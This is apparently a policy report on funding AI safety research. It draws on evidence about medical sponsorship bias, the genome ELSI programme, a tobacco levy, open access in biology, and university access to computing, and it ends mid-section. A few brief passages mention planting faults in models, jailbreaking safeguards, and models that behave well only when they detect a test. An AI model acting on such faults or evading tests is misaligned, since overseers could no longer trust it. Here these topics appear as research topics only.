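Medicine is the best field for checking whether company funding changes what researchers find or report, because companies and governments both pay for trials of the same drugs and most published trials name their sponsors. Company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. But much of the difference seems to come from companies not publishing disappointing trials, and a government could deal with part of that problem without funding the research.

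### Company-sponsored drug and device studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. It combines evidence from 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021).

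The main measure is the risk ratio, which here is the share of company studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. The ratio for favourable results is 1.27, so if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company studies would.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, company studies against others | 95% range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
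| Results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Findings on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Four papers on harms are too few to support a finding either way. The last row shows that company-funded papers were more likely to have conclusions that their results didn't support.

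Company-funded studies were no worse than others on the usual checks of quality. They did as well at randomly assigning patients to treatments, concealing the assignments in advance and following patients to the end, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A doctor who checked each paper for these flaws would therefore find no reason to trust the company-funded ones less.

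The difference can persist because such checks examine how well a trial answers its question, and a company can gain its advantage before the trial starts or after it ends. It can compare a new drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one, and then run the trial perfectly. It can also leave the trial unpublished if the result disappoints, and checking published papers for missing outcomes won't reveal that trial.

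Sismondo adds that companies that sponsor medical research usually control it. They spend roughly 70% to 75% of their clinical trial money on contract research firms, which work to the company's plan, rather than on grants to independent scientists. Company statisticians often analyse the data, and hired writers often draft the papers that professors sign. The Cochrane ratios are therefore a better guide to what a frontier company publishes about its own models than to the research a professor does with a donation from one.

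Company-funded trials could also succeed more often without anyone being unscrupulous, if companies mostly pay to test drugs they have good reason to think will work.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, when Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor, it paid for comparisons with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in only one of the three that others funded.

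Oostrom compared randomised, double-blind trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same competitors, with and without the manufacturer's involvement. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. It was the most effective treatment in its trial about 67% of the time with the manufacturer involved and 39% without. Companies' skill at choosing effective drugs can't explain the gap, because the drugs were the same.

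Unpublished trials explain a large part of the sponsorship effect. Better results were more likely to be published for sponsored drugs, and this link was much weaker for unsponsored ones. Oostrom also looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and had results for only 23% of them. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she did have, adding them all would remove about 90% of the sponsorship effect. Milder assumptions give 20% or 50%, and she calls the calculation rough.

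She found little sign that sponsors chose different doses, patients or trial lengths for the same comparison. Together, these choices account for an estimated 4% of the effect, but the uncertainty range extends to 45%, so they could still matter. She deliberately left the choice of competing drug out of her analysis. In the wider data, companies did pick weaker competitors, as Sismondo's account would predict.

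Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect has been significantly smaller since then. Rules on reporting results changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Still, this is the most useful finding for a government on a tight budget, because a public register costs far less than replacing companies' research.

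Joint funding may also reduce a sponsor's influence on findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly. These were highly cited trials of possibly quite different drugs, so the gap may have other causes, and 80% is still very high.

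Researchers without company money can also exaggerate. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs reported larger benefits than company-sponsored ones. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for an expensive human trial wants accurate animal results, while an academic wants a striking paper. Yet 18 of the 19 company-sponsored studies drew a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

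### When federal money falls and company money rises

Funding can also change what researchers work on and who gets to use the results. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when American federal funding for a narrow field of research suddenly and temporarily fell by at least 40%. They linked 2001–2017 grant records from 22 universities to tax records, patents and a database of biomedical papers, then compared about 18,000 people in fields with and without such cuts, before and after. The cuts seemed unrelated to the researchers or the promise of their fields, which makes this a good natural experiment.

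A cut reduced a researcher's total funding by 14%. In fields where companies fund any university research, private funding rose by 29%, which made up only part of the loss. Three kinds of output changed:

- **Publications fell by about 15%.** The losses were mostly in basic research, in papers that other scientists cite often and in prestigious journals. Professors accounted for the whole decline.
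- **Patents roughly doubled,** from a low base of about one researcher in 430 each year. The extra patents tended to be narrow and rarely cited, and more of them belonged to companies.
- **High-tech start-ups fell by about 80%.** Graduate students and postdocs, who found most of them, were hit hardest.

Less money would explain fewer papers and fewer start-ups, but it can't easily explain more patents. Babina and colleagues think the contracts are responsible. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their results, while company contracts give the sponsor broad rights to them. Over 40% of the company-owned patents went to a company that was funding the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

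The publication result is the least certain of the three because the total varies a lot from year to year, though the decline in prestigious journals is clearer. The database also leaves out most computer science. A frontier company that sponsors a university project may care less about a patent than about keeping test questions, code or an embarrassing result private. The study doesn't measure how often that happens, but it shows that replacing public money with company money can make research less open even if every finding is correct.

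Governments can also use company funding to justify cutting public funding. In 2004, when the US government reduced DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, part of its justification was that companies were paying for more university research. A finance minister could likewise cite OpenAI's donations to AI safety as a reason to cut public funding for it.

### The genome project paid for its own critics

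Government money has interests attached too, as it did in the Human Genome Project. James Watson, who became the project's head in 1988, announced at a press conference that it should pay for research on its own ethical and social consequences. The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme began in 1990. Its share of the project's budget was 3% at first and rose to 5% in 1991, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Congress made 5% the minimum.

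That was a small part of a very large budget, but it made the National Institutes of Health the world's biggest public funder of bioethics research, according to *Adapt or perish?*. By 1994 the programme had spent almost $20 million. *We have never been ELSI researchers* lists its early priorities as the privacy and fair use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, the conduct of genetics research, and education.

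The programme created a field of research that barely existed before. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* credits that field with several policy changes and notes that Canada, Australia and Britain started similar programmes. In 2008 Congress barred American health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, a danger ELSI researchers had studied from the start. Patients' groups and politicians had campaigned for the law for years, so it would be hard to tell how much the research contributed.

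Critics thought Watson had bought protection. He said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) repeats a second-hand report that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". People inside and outside the project called the money an "unavoidable political tax". Some scholars argued that researchers who shared a budget with the geneticists could do nothing but help the public accept genetics. Others worried that the grants would make bioethicists beholden to the project, or draw them away from more urgent problems in medicine.

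The programme also had little power. Hanna (1995) records the objection that its working group was neither a commission nor a regulator, and couldn't control anything in the public interest. Independent reviewers complained in 2000 that too few kinds of people were taking part.

Defenders of the ELSI programme point to the projects it was willing to fund. Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics* mentions studies of the mapping of indigenous peoples' genes, gene banks' effects on disadvantaged groups, and the search for genes for "criminal tendencies", all of which could have embarrassed the geneticists. Boyer and McEwen, who both helped to run the programme, accept in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that it began as a "political afterthought" but say it gradually became an integral part of the Human Genome Project.

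None of this establishes whether the programme's money made its researchers' conclusions less critical. Testing that would require comparing papers by ELSI grant holders with papers on the same questions by scholars who had other funding, much as Oostrom compared trials. Watson's motives are weak evidence, because a programme set up to deflect criticism can still fund honest critics. But the ethics budget was a share of the genome budget, so a study that persuaded Congress to shrink the genome project would also have reduced the money for ethics.

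### Tobacco companies pay, but don't choose

For decades, American tobacco companies funded research through their own council and used it to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. A 2009 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate their products and charge them for it. The law sets the total charge for each year, and each company pays according to its market share. A company can't reduce its bill by complaining about the FDA's research, and the FDA doesn't lose income when people smoke less.

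Part of the money pays for the Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science, which are based mainly at universities. The FDA says what it needs to know, while the National Institutes of Health organises the scientific review of applications and administers the grants. Each centre combines several research projects with shared services and training for new researchers, so it can support some of the staff that grants for single projects do not cover. The first centres opened in 2013. The latest awards were made in 2023 and were due to run until 2028.

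Their research includes questions that a tobacco company would have little reason to ask. For instance, researchers at the University of Southern California's centre followed teenagers who had never smoked and found that those who used e-cigarettes were more likely to start smoking. Teenagers who try e-cigarettes may be more inclined to smoke anyway, so this doesn't prove that e-cigarettes lead to smoking. The finding is still useful to a regulator deciding which flavours and devices to allow.

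A levy on AI developers could work in much the same way. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with sales of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year, well above OpenAI's total contribution to the Alignment Project. The company would have no say in who received the money. A legislature would need to define the products carefully. The tobacco law listed cigarettes, cigars and several other products, but not e-cigarettes, so e-cigarette makers paid no fee even while the centres were studying their products. An AI levy based on computing power could similarly miss a developer that found a way to train dangerous models with less of it.

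The levy removes the companies' discretion but leaves the regulator with considerable discretion. The fees also pay for inspections, reviews of new products and public campaigns, and officials can decide to spend less on research. Researchers who want another grant may also hesitate to conclude that the FDA has made a mistake. A legislature could reserve a fixed share of an AI levy for universities and give the money to a research council rather than to the AI regulator.

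### What is known about AI

Nobody seems to have measured how funding affects findings in AI research, as Oostrom did for antidepressants. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, and that universities now struggle to reproduce or challenge claims about the newest models. They want universities to stop competing at the frontier and act as a counterweight to private interests instead. This is a reasonable job for a university, but they argue for it without measurements, and both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore.

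The best evidence on research topics is still the 2024 count by Delaney and colleagues, but it covers only what companies' own researchers publish. It doesn't show whether professors change their subject after taking a company's grant, which matters more for the design of public programmes.

The two main sources of bias in medicine both have close equivalents in AI. A developer can choose a weak rival for its new model, such as an older model or a competitor's model that it hasn't set up properly. It can also run many tests and publish only the flattering ones. If a safety filter does nothing, each test might have an even chance of making it look slightly helpful. A company that runs four independent tests and publishes the best will then report a favourable result 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), even though each test was fair. A university group that runs one test and publishes it whatever the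 result will report a favourable one half the time.

Publicly registering planned safety tests would help, as registration seems to have done in medicine. Readers could see when a company had announced four tests and reported one. Registration would work less well for exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance which experiment will matter, and companies could choose not to register tests of models they haven't released. Academics should have to register their tests too, since they also prefer exciting results.

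An AI version of Oostrom's study would need the same models and the same kinds of test under different sponsors. Researchers could collect every published comparison of two models' safety and check whether each model looks better when its own developer funded the comparison. Oostrom found a larger effect when she looked only at trials with industry funding, as might be expected if rival companies bias results in opposite directions. AI companies compete just as hard, so an effect of sponsorship should be easy to find if it exists.

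### The companies behind the Alignment Project

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services give the Alignment Project money or other support. The project's researchers may want to criticise models made by these companies, or by companies in which they have a large stake. OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 of the 60 awards at their average size. The UK government's announcement of the awards gives no separate figures for the other three companies. UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, and several philanthropic and investment groups also support the fund.

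The companies are much less involved in the research than a drug company is in its trials. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs the competition, and a selection board makes the final decision. A Stanford group that wins an award deals mainly with the Institute, and no company statistician analyses its data. Judging by the evidence from medicine, this separation should remove much of the risk of bias.

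Funders can still have some influence through the rules on scoring and publication, which can vary by funder. The National Science Foundation gave its donors no say in choosing projects for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The simplest improvement would be to pool all the companies' money, give every team an unconditional right to publish, and bar developers' employees from scoring.

The advisory board needs similar care. One of its seven members, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which isn't among the listed donors. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, though the government lists only his professorship at Carnegie Mellon. People with this experience are useful advisers, and excluding everyone connected to a frontier company would weaken the board. But the UK government says the board leads the project, so its role in choosing awards ought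 to be clear. Publishing a register of members' interests and a list of the decisions each member stayed out of would cost almost nothing.

Even when a fund awards its grants fairly, donors can influence which research gets done by choosing which fund to support. Alignment research helps companies make models that do what customers want, and Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the project "complements our internal alignment work". A fund for research into whether companies mislead regulators about their models would probably attract fewer corporate donors. If public programmes grow where companies are willing to share the cost, companies will shape the field even if they never score a proposal. Governments can correct for this by paying the full cost of research that no company wants to support.

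University researchers also have personal reasons to soften their criticism of AI companies. A student may hope for a job at Anthropic, and a professor may need early access to OpenAI's next model. Grant agreements don't list these interests. A funder could ask applicants to declare job offers, consulting fees, shares and free computing, as medical journals ask authors to do, although declarations only warn readers about bias and don't remove it.

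### Governments want people to use AI

Government funding replaces a company's interests with a government's. British ministers want AI in public services and hope it will help the economy grow. When the Alignment Project's first awards were announced, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The government also expected progress in alignment to support AI systems that shorten medical scans and create jobs.

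Critics of the genome programme would recognise this reasoning. Research that makes AI more reliable serves the public and the government equally well. Their interests diverge when a study finds that a system is unreliable and nobody knows how to fix it, especially if a hospital or tax office has already bought it. An official could make such findings rarer without suppressing any study, by funding fewer proposals that seemed likely to produce them.

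A government buying AI also has a stronger reason than the seller to learn about faults before the contract is signed, because ministers will get much of the blame if a public system fails. This incentive is weaker after the purchase, and weaker still when the minister responsible is also trying to persuade an AI company to build data centres in the country.

To limit government influence on findings, ministers usually set only a programme's size and broad subject, while a research council chooses the projects and the researchers decide whether to publish. The Alignment Project is closer to government, because the AI Security Institute is part of a department that promotes the AI industry, and the institute's scientists mentor the teams it funds. Money from Canada and Australia adds some variety, but their governments also want to benefit from AI. A university group that gets grants from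 a government and a foundation, and none from the company it is testing, still has sponsors to please, but those sponsors are less likely to want the same answer.

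## Whether open results and tools speed up research

University teams can keep their data and code private even if they take no company money. Supporters of public funding want grants to require sharing, partly because they expect open results and tools to let other researchers work faster. Comparing open research with closed research wouldn't test that expectation, because scientists may be more or less willing to share their best work. Biology has better evidence, because outside events have sometimes changed who could use a research material after scientists had made it.

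### Mice that became easy to get

In the 1980s biologists learned to engineer mice for particular experiments. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let a scientist switch off a gene in one tissue, such as the liver. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on both. A university scientist who wanted to use the mice needed a costly licence, had to report to DuPont every year and might owe the company royalties on anything that came of the research.

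NIH signed agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that relaxed these terms. Academics could then get the mice by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The agreements did not affect knock-out mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene, so these mice make a good comparison group.

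Scientists who use a mouse strain normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations roughly measure its use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tracked citations for 2,171 strains, of which 130 were Cre-lox or Onco. The agreements raised annual citations for those 130 by about 30%, according to Aghion's lecture on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016). The increase was 22% in the short term and 43% later.

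Much of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never used the strain rose by 38%. Citations by those who had used it rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. Papers citing the strains also used 26% more keywords that were new for that strain, but no more of the keywords already in use. Cheaper access seems to have led people to try different experiments, which fits the argument for variety in research.

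The 30% figure probably overstates the gain to science as a whole, because some biologists who would have used a knock-out mouse may have switched to a Cre-lox mouse without doing any more research. The estimate also depends on the method. When Aghion and his colleagues allowed the two groups of mice to follow different trends, the initial increase fell to about 15%, though it then grew by about 5% a year.

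Murray and colleagues found no drop in the creation of new engineered mice, although companies often argue that nobody will make new tools if everyone can use them cheaply. But the agreements covered only research inside nonprofit institutions, so DuPont could still charge companies. The study therefore supports cheap, simple access for academics more directly than free access for everyone.

### Genes that stayed private for two years

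The Human Genome Project made its researchers post each gene online within 24 hours of sequencing it. Celera, a private company, began sequencing the genome in 1999 and stopped in 2001. It let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions applied to a gene until the public project had sequenced it too, which everyone expected to happen by 2003. Drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year rather than wait.

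*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared 1,682 Celera genes with genes that the public project sequenced first. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications about its links to diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for the average public gene from the same year. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

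Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. After adjusting for earlier research on each gene, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

Her most convincing test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on the genes didn't predict which would come first. Scientists were soon publishing about as much each year on one group as on the other, but in 2008 they still knew of fewer links to traits for the genes released in 2003. The results fit a pattern in which an extra year of restrictions set research back by a year and scientists never caught up.

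Williams doesn't conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company appeared, and faster sequencing may have been worth more than the lost research. She suggests that a lump-sum reward could have been better than exclusive rights. Similarly, a government could buy a company's best AI safety tests and publish them.

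### When patents make little difference

However, a later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), suggests that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. It used successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to identify which genes had patents. The patented genes were already more valuable before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading. The study dealt with this problem in two ways, and both led to the same conclusion.

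The result is consistent with the study of Celera. An inventor has to disclose an invention to patent it, and many patent owners never pursue university scientists. Celera, by contrast, restricted the data themselves by contract, and DuPont enforced its patents. If that explains the difference, whether researchers can get and use the material in practice matters more than who owns it.

A company that patents a way of reading a model's internal activity but publishes the method and code might do less harm than a professor who has no patents but never posts the questions from a safety test. Funders should therefore check that other people can download and run the material.

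### Living libraries

Open access to a biological material is little use if the only sample has died. Government-funded biological resource centres, which MIT News describes as "living libraries", employ people to keep cells and microbes alive, check that each sample matches its label, and send copies to other scientists.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, found that putting a research material in a resource centre led more scientists to build on the original discovery. Centres tend to collect important materials, which scientists would probably have used a lot anyway. Furman and Stern therefore studied materials that moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They compared the change in later research after a move with the change for discoveries whose materials hadn't moved.

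This is the closest evidence for paying support staff and requiring openness together, but it doesn't separate their effects. Scientists may have cited a discovery more because they could get the cells, because they trusted them, or because they learned of them from the centre's catalogue. A government that paid for a public archive without anyone to check its contents might get much less benefit.

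The mouse study also depended on staff at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, who bred the mice and sent them out under the NIH agreements. Before 1999, the laboratory had already been supplying Onco mice, against DuPont's wishes, but not Cre-lox mice. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox strains and 27% for Onco strains, as we would expect if a reliable supplier was part of the benefit. But the study included only 28 Cre-lox strains, so the difference could be due to chance.

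*The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* reports that American collections of living organisms usually belong to universities or other research institutions, and that many have trouble securing their long-term future.

### What AI safety researchers can share

AI safety has its own research materials, and several need the same kind of care as a collection of cells.

| Material | What another group can do with it | What goes wrong without upkeep |
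|---|---|---|
| Evaluation suite: a set of safety tests with a scoring program | Run the same tests on a new model and compare the results | The tests stop working when a company changes how software connects to its model |
| Interpretability tool: software for examining a model's internal activity | Look for signs of deception without writing the software first | The tool can't read newer kinds of model |
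| Open-weight model | Repeat an experiment on exactly the same system | Copies stay usable, but newer models behave differently |
| Dataset of failures: records of AI systems behaving badly | Study rare mistakes that no single group would see often | Duplicates and wrong labels build up |

Software is much cheaper to share than an engineered mouse strain. Creating a new strain took at least 18 months, while anyone can copy a test program in seconds. Most of the cost of sharing software is therefore the salary of the person who repairs the program and answers questions. If a shared tool saves 20 groups three months of engineering each, it saves five years of work, enough to justify paying one full-time maintainer for five years. The saving is smaller if some groups would have managed without the tool.

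Publishing a safety test can also make it unreliable. Once the questions are online, they may end up in the next model's training data, and the model could then pass by reproducing memorized answers. A university group can publish the scoring program and some sample questions, keep the rest private, and replace them from time to time. Support staff are then also needed to keep the private questions and run the test for other people.

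Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the best-known publicly funded tool of this kind. The institute released it in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A researcher can write a test once and run it on models from different companies. Inspect sends the questions, records the answers and applies the scoring rules. It can also give an AI agent a closed environment, so that a mistake doesn't damage a real computer.

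Other organisations use Inspect. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, had built its own testing software but has been moving to Inspect and recommends it for new projects. This is better evidence of use than download counts, since automated systems may download the same package every time they run. Replacing a working system takes time, and METR presumably thought the change was worth it.

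Inspect's popularity doesn't show how much research it has added, because its users might otherwise have written a simpler program in a fortnight or used a company's free tool. The biology studies could estimate such an effect because access changed for some materials but not for others. A similar AI study could take models whose developers released the weights some time after launch, and compare the change in research on them after the release with the change for similar models that stayed closed.

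### When openness helps the wrong people

If openness brings in newcomers with new ideas, some of them may be criminals. The biology studies can't rule this out, and in one way they strengthen the objection, because they suggest that open access attracts people the original researchers had never met.

People who worry about openness point out that a team that withholds a result can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. If a university group publishes a general way to get past the safeguards on AI models, a company can fix the model it runs on its own computers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Developers also have to block every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

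Safety research may also make AI more capable, as training with human feedback did. An explanation of how a model plans could help a company build one that plans better, and a careless developer could treat a test for a dangerous ability as a target. Publishing such work could increase the danger it was meant to reduce if it helps developers build powerful systems sooner, before anyone can control them.

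Secrecy also has drawbacks. If a university group can find a flaw in a model, a determined attacker may find it too, and a hospital that uses the model can't protect itself from a flaw nobody has disclosed. Mistakes also last longer when outsiders can't check the work. Three precautions can reduce the risk of publishing while keeping much of the benefit.

In a staged release, researchers tell the developer about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period. Security researchers already do this with ordinary software, often with a limit of about 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could delay an embarrassing paper indefinitely. Developers can also release models in stages. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model in November. Staging gives people time to prepare, but it can't repair an open-weight model already on thousands of computers.

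A university or government institute can keep dangerous material in a **restricted dataset** and share it only with researchers it has checked. Medical researchers often get patients' genetic data on similar terms. The checks could become as off-putting as DuPont's licence and shut out the newcomers who benefit most from access. NIH kept some paperwork but cut it to one page. A similar form might suit most AI safety data, with stricter checks for the small part that could cause serious harm.

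A paper can describe the kind of weakness the researchers found and how often their attack succeeded, but leave out the exact, harmful instructions. Readers then have to take the result partly on trust. A second team could see the full details in confidence, repeat the experiment and report whether it worked. The AI Security Institute could do this for British universities, provided it published its findings even when they embarrassed the government.

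These precautions work best against misuse. They do little to stop safety research from advancing AI capabilities, because AI companies are meant to read and use it. But companies have far more engineers and computing power than universities, so they would probably discover most commercially useful ideas soon anyway. This is less reassuring for an unusual idea that no company is working on, and a funder should review such a proposal carefully before promising to publish everything.

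Much university safety research carries little risk of either kind. A study of how organisations investigate AI accidents or a test of whether chatbots admit their mistakes gives attackers almost nothing. The small part of safety research that needs protection does not justify keeping all of it secret.

### What grant terms require

Current programmes rarely settle these questions in advance. The Alignment Project gives its funders a licence to use the results but decides case by case what researchers may publish. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems asked for a data-sharing plan rather than the data. X-Labs teams own their intellectual property.

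Deciding case by case what to publish is reasonable when some research is dangerous, but it leaves researchers unsure what they may release and gives officials an easy way to withhold bad news. A grant agreement could instead name a standard open licence for code and data, set a date for releasing them, and list the grounds for an exception, which would not include embarrassment to a company. If a funder wanted to withhold something, a small panel that included outside researchers could decide within a month and set a date to review the decision. If the panel agreed, the funder could publish a short notice that it had withheld a result and why, so that other researchers would know the result existed and could ask about it.

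## Whether universities can reach the models and computing they need

Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, supports public funding for AI safety research but doubts that ordinary grants would achieve much. In *The case for federally funded AI research*, published in The Hill, he argued that academics' "binding constraint" is access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI research. He said more money without more chips would only worsen the shortage. He wanted the US government to build AI computing centres for academics and public agencies, on the sole condition that users publish their results.

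If Ball is right, an engineer's salary is wasted on a group that has no chips to run experiments on. A group might also lack access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and internal activity, or to records that only the developer has, such as training data and incident logs.

One of Ball's own examples was memorisation, which happens when a model reproduces articles from its training data. To find out how much of the *New York Times* ChatGPT has memorised, researchers would need to know what OpenAI trained it on, and more computing power wouldn't give them that information. They could study memorisation in general with a model such as OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

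| Kind of access | Questions universities can study without it | Questions they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of chips | Does a chatbot admit its mistakes? How should organisations investigate AI accidents? | Which dangerous abilities appear as a very large model trains? |
| Weights and internals | How often does a commercial chatbot give dangerous advice to an ordinary user? | Does the model behave well only because it detects a test? Would a little extra training remove its safeguards? |
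| Company data on training and incidents | Can someone plant a fault in an open-weight model, and can others find it? | Had the model already seen the test questions? What did a company's AI agents do before an accident? |

### Public computers for academics

Universities have far less computing power than companies. In 2024, academics who had any GPUs typically had between one and eight, according to Klyman and colleagues. Princeton announced it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

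The main American response is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government-funded computers, along with chips, software and credits donated by companies. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five university systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips, and many older ones. NAIRR users share some of these machines with other scientists.

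An application to NAIRR is under three pages. Applicants get a decision within three months, then wait another one to three weeks for access. Interpretability, security and trust are among the priority topics, so a lot of AI safety research qualifies. Users must publish what they produce.

In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center won $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a lasting service, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. NSF had already announced about $100 million for state and regional hubs. It expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million, each over five years, according to *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). The hubs cannot spend this money on computers or cloud services. Each group of universities has to get those from its state government,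 companies or donors, so the states with the least computing may also find it hardest to win a hub.

Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a computer in Bristol with 5,448 modern chips, four times as many as those five American systems have together. A second computer, Zenith in Cambridge, recently joined the resource. The government has committed over £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030, according to DSIT (2026).

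British universities have two main ways to get computing time. The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), which researchers must use within three months. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists resistance to attack and clear explanations of a model's behaviour among the eligible topics. Applicants should get access about a month after applying, and if there are too many good proposals, UKRI chooses between them partly by lottery.

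The larger route, the *AI open access call* (2026), offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours per project from a total of 8 million, and closed in July. Its priority fields included fusion, materials and medicine, but not AI safety. A safety group could have applied under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software tools, but its proposal would not have fit that category neatly. Officials can pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

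A university team that needs 30,000 hours fits neither route, because that is too many for Gateway and too few for the open access call. Small and medium-sized organisations have a third route, with up to 20,000 hours, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing for businesses and researchers, according to Western News (2026). Its first AI cluster dedicated to academic research, TamIA in Quebec, will have 75 servers when complete, according to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Scientists can apply to EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, for six months of access and get a decision within a month of each deadline, according to IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. But EuroHPC JU warns that high demand may limit what is available.

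### What one allocation buys

A Gateway allocation of 10,000 GPU hours equals fewer than five chips running continuously for three months, or all of Isambard-AI running for less than two hours. That is still enough for some serious safety experiments.

Suppose a team wants to know whether safety training removes a fault from a model or merely hides it. The researchers take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and plant one of five faults in it. They then try one of four kinds of safety training, and run every combination three times in case one result is a fluke. Each run takes 16 GPUs for ten hours, and testing the finished model takes four GPUs for five hours. NAIRR's *Generalized Resource Estimation* recommends multiplying runs by hours by GPUs, then adding a buffer, often 20% to 30%, for debugging and failed attempts. With these invented but realistic figures, the calculation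 is:

- Training: 60 runs × 10 hours × 16 GPUs = 9,600 GPU hours
- Testing: 60 models × 5 hours × 4 GPUs = 1,200 GPU hours
- Buffer of 25%: 2,700 GPU hours
- Total: 13,500 GPU hours

The experiment needs about a third more computing hours than the team has. UKRI allows one top-up of 50% for teams that have used over 90% of their hours and still have time left, which would be enough. Otherwise the team could run each combination twice instead of three times, which would take 9,000 hours but make flukes harder to spot.

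If a cloud company charged £2 per GPU hour, the full experiment would cost £27,000. That is about four and a half months of a senior engineer's pay and on-costs, or 6% of an average Alignment Project grant. Ball's argument is wrong for experiments of this size, because a team with a normal grant could rent the chips. The team would still need someone to write the training code, run 60 jobs and work out why any of them crashed.

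Ball's argument is much stronger for big experiments. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) describe an AI agent that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. Training it took 720 GPUs nine days, or about 156,000 GPU hours, and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They thought even prestigious European and American grants couldn't support spending on that scale, especially as most experiments fail the first time. Britain's open access call, now closed, let universities request that much GPU time, on faster chips, if their topic fitted.

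Training a frontier model from scratch with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois audit law, would take the whole of Isambard-AI about 530 days. This assumes that each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second and that nobody else used the machine. Universities can't study how dangerous abilities develop during a training run of that size unless a company lets them observe one.

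### Do academics study obsolete models?

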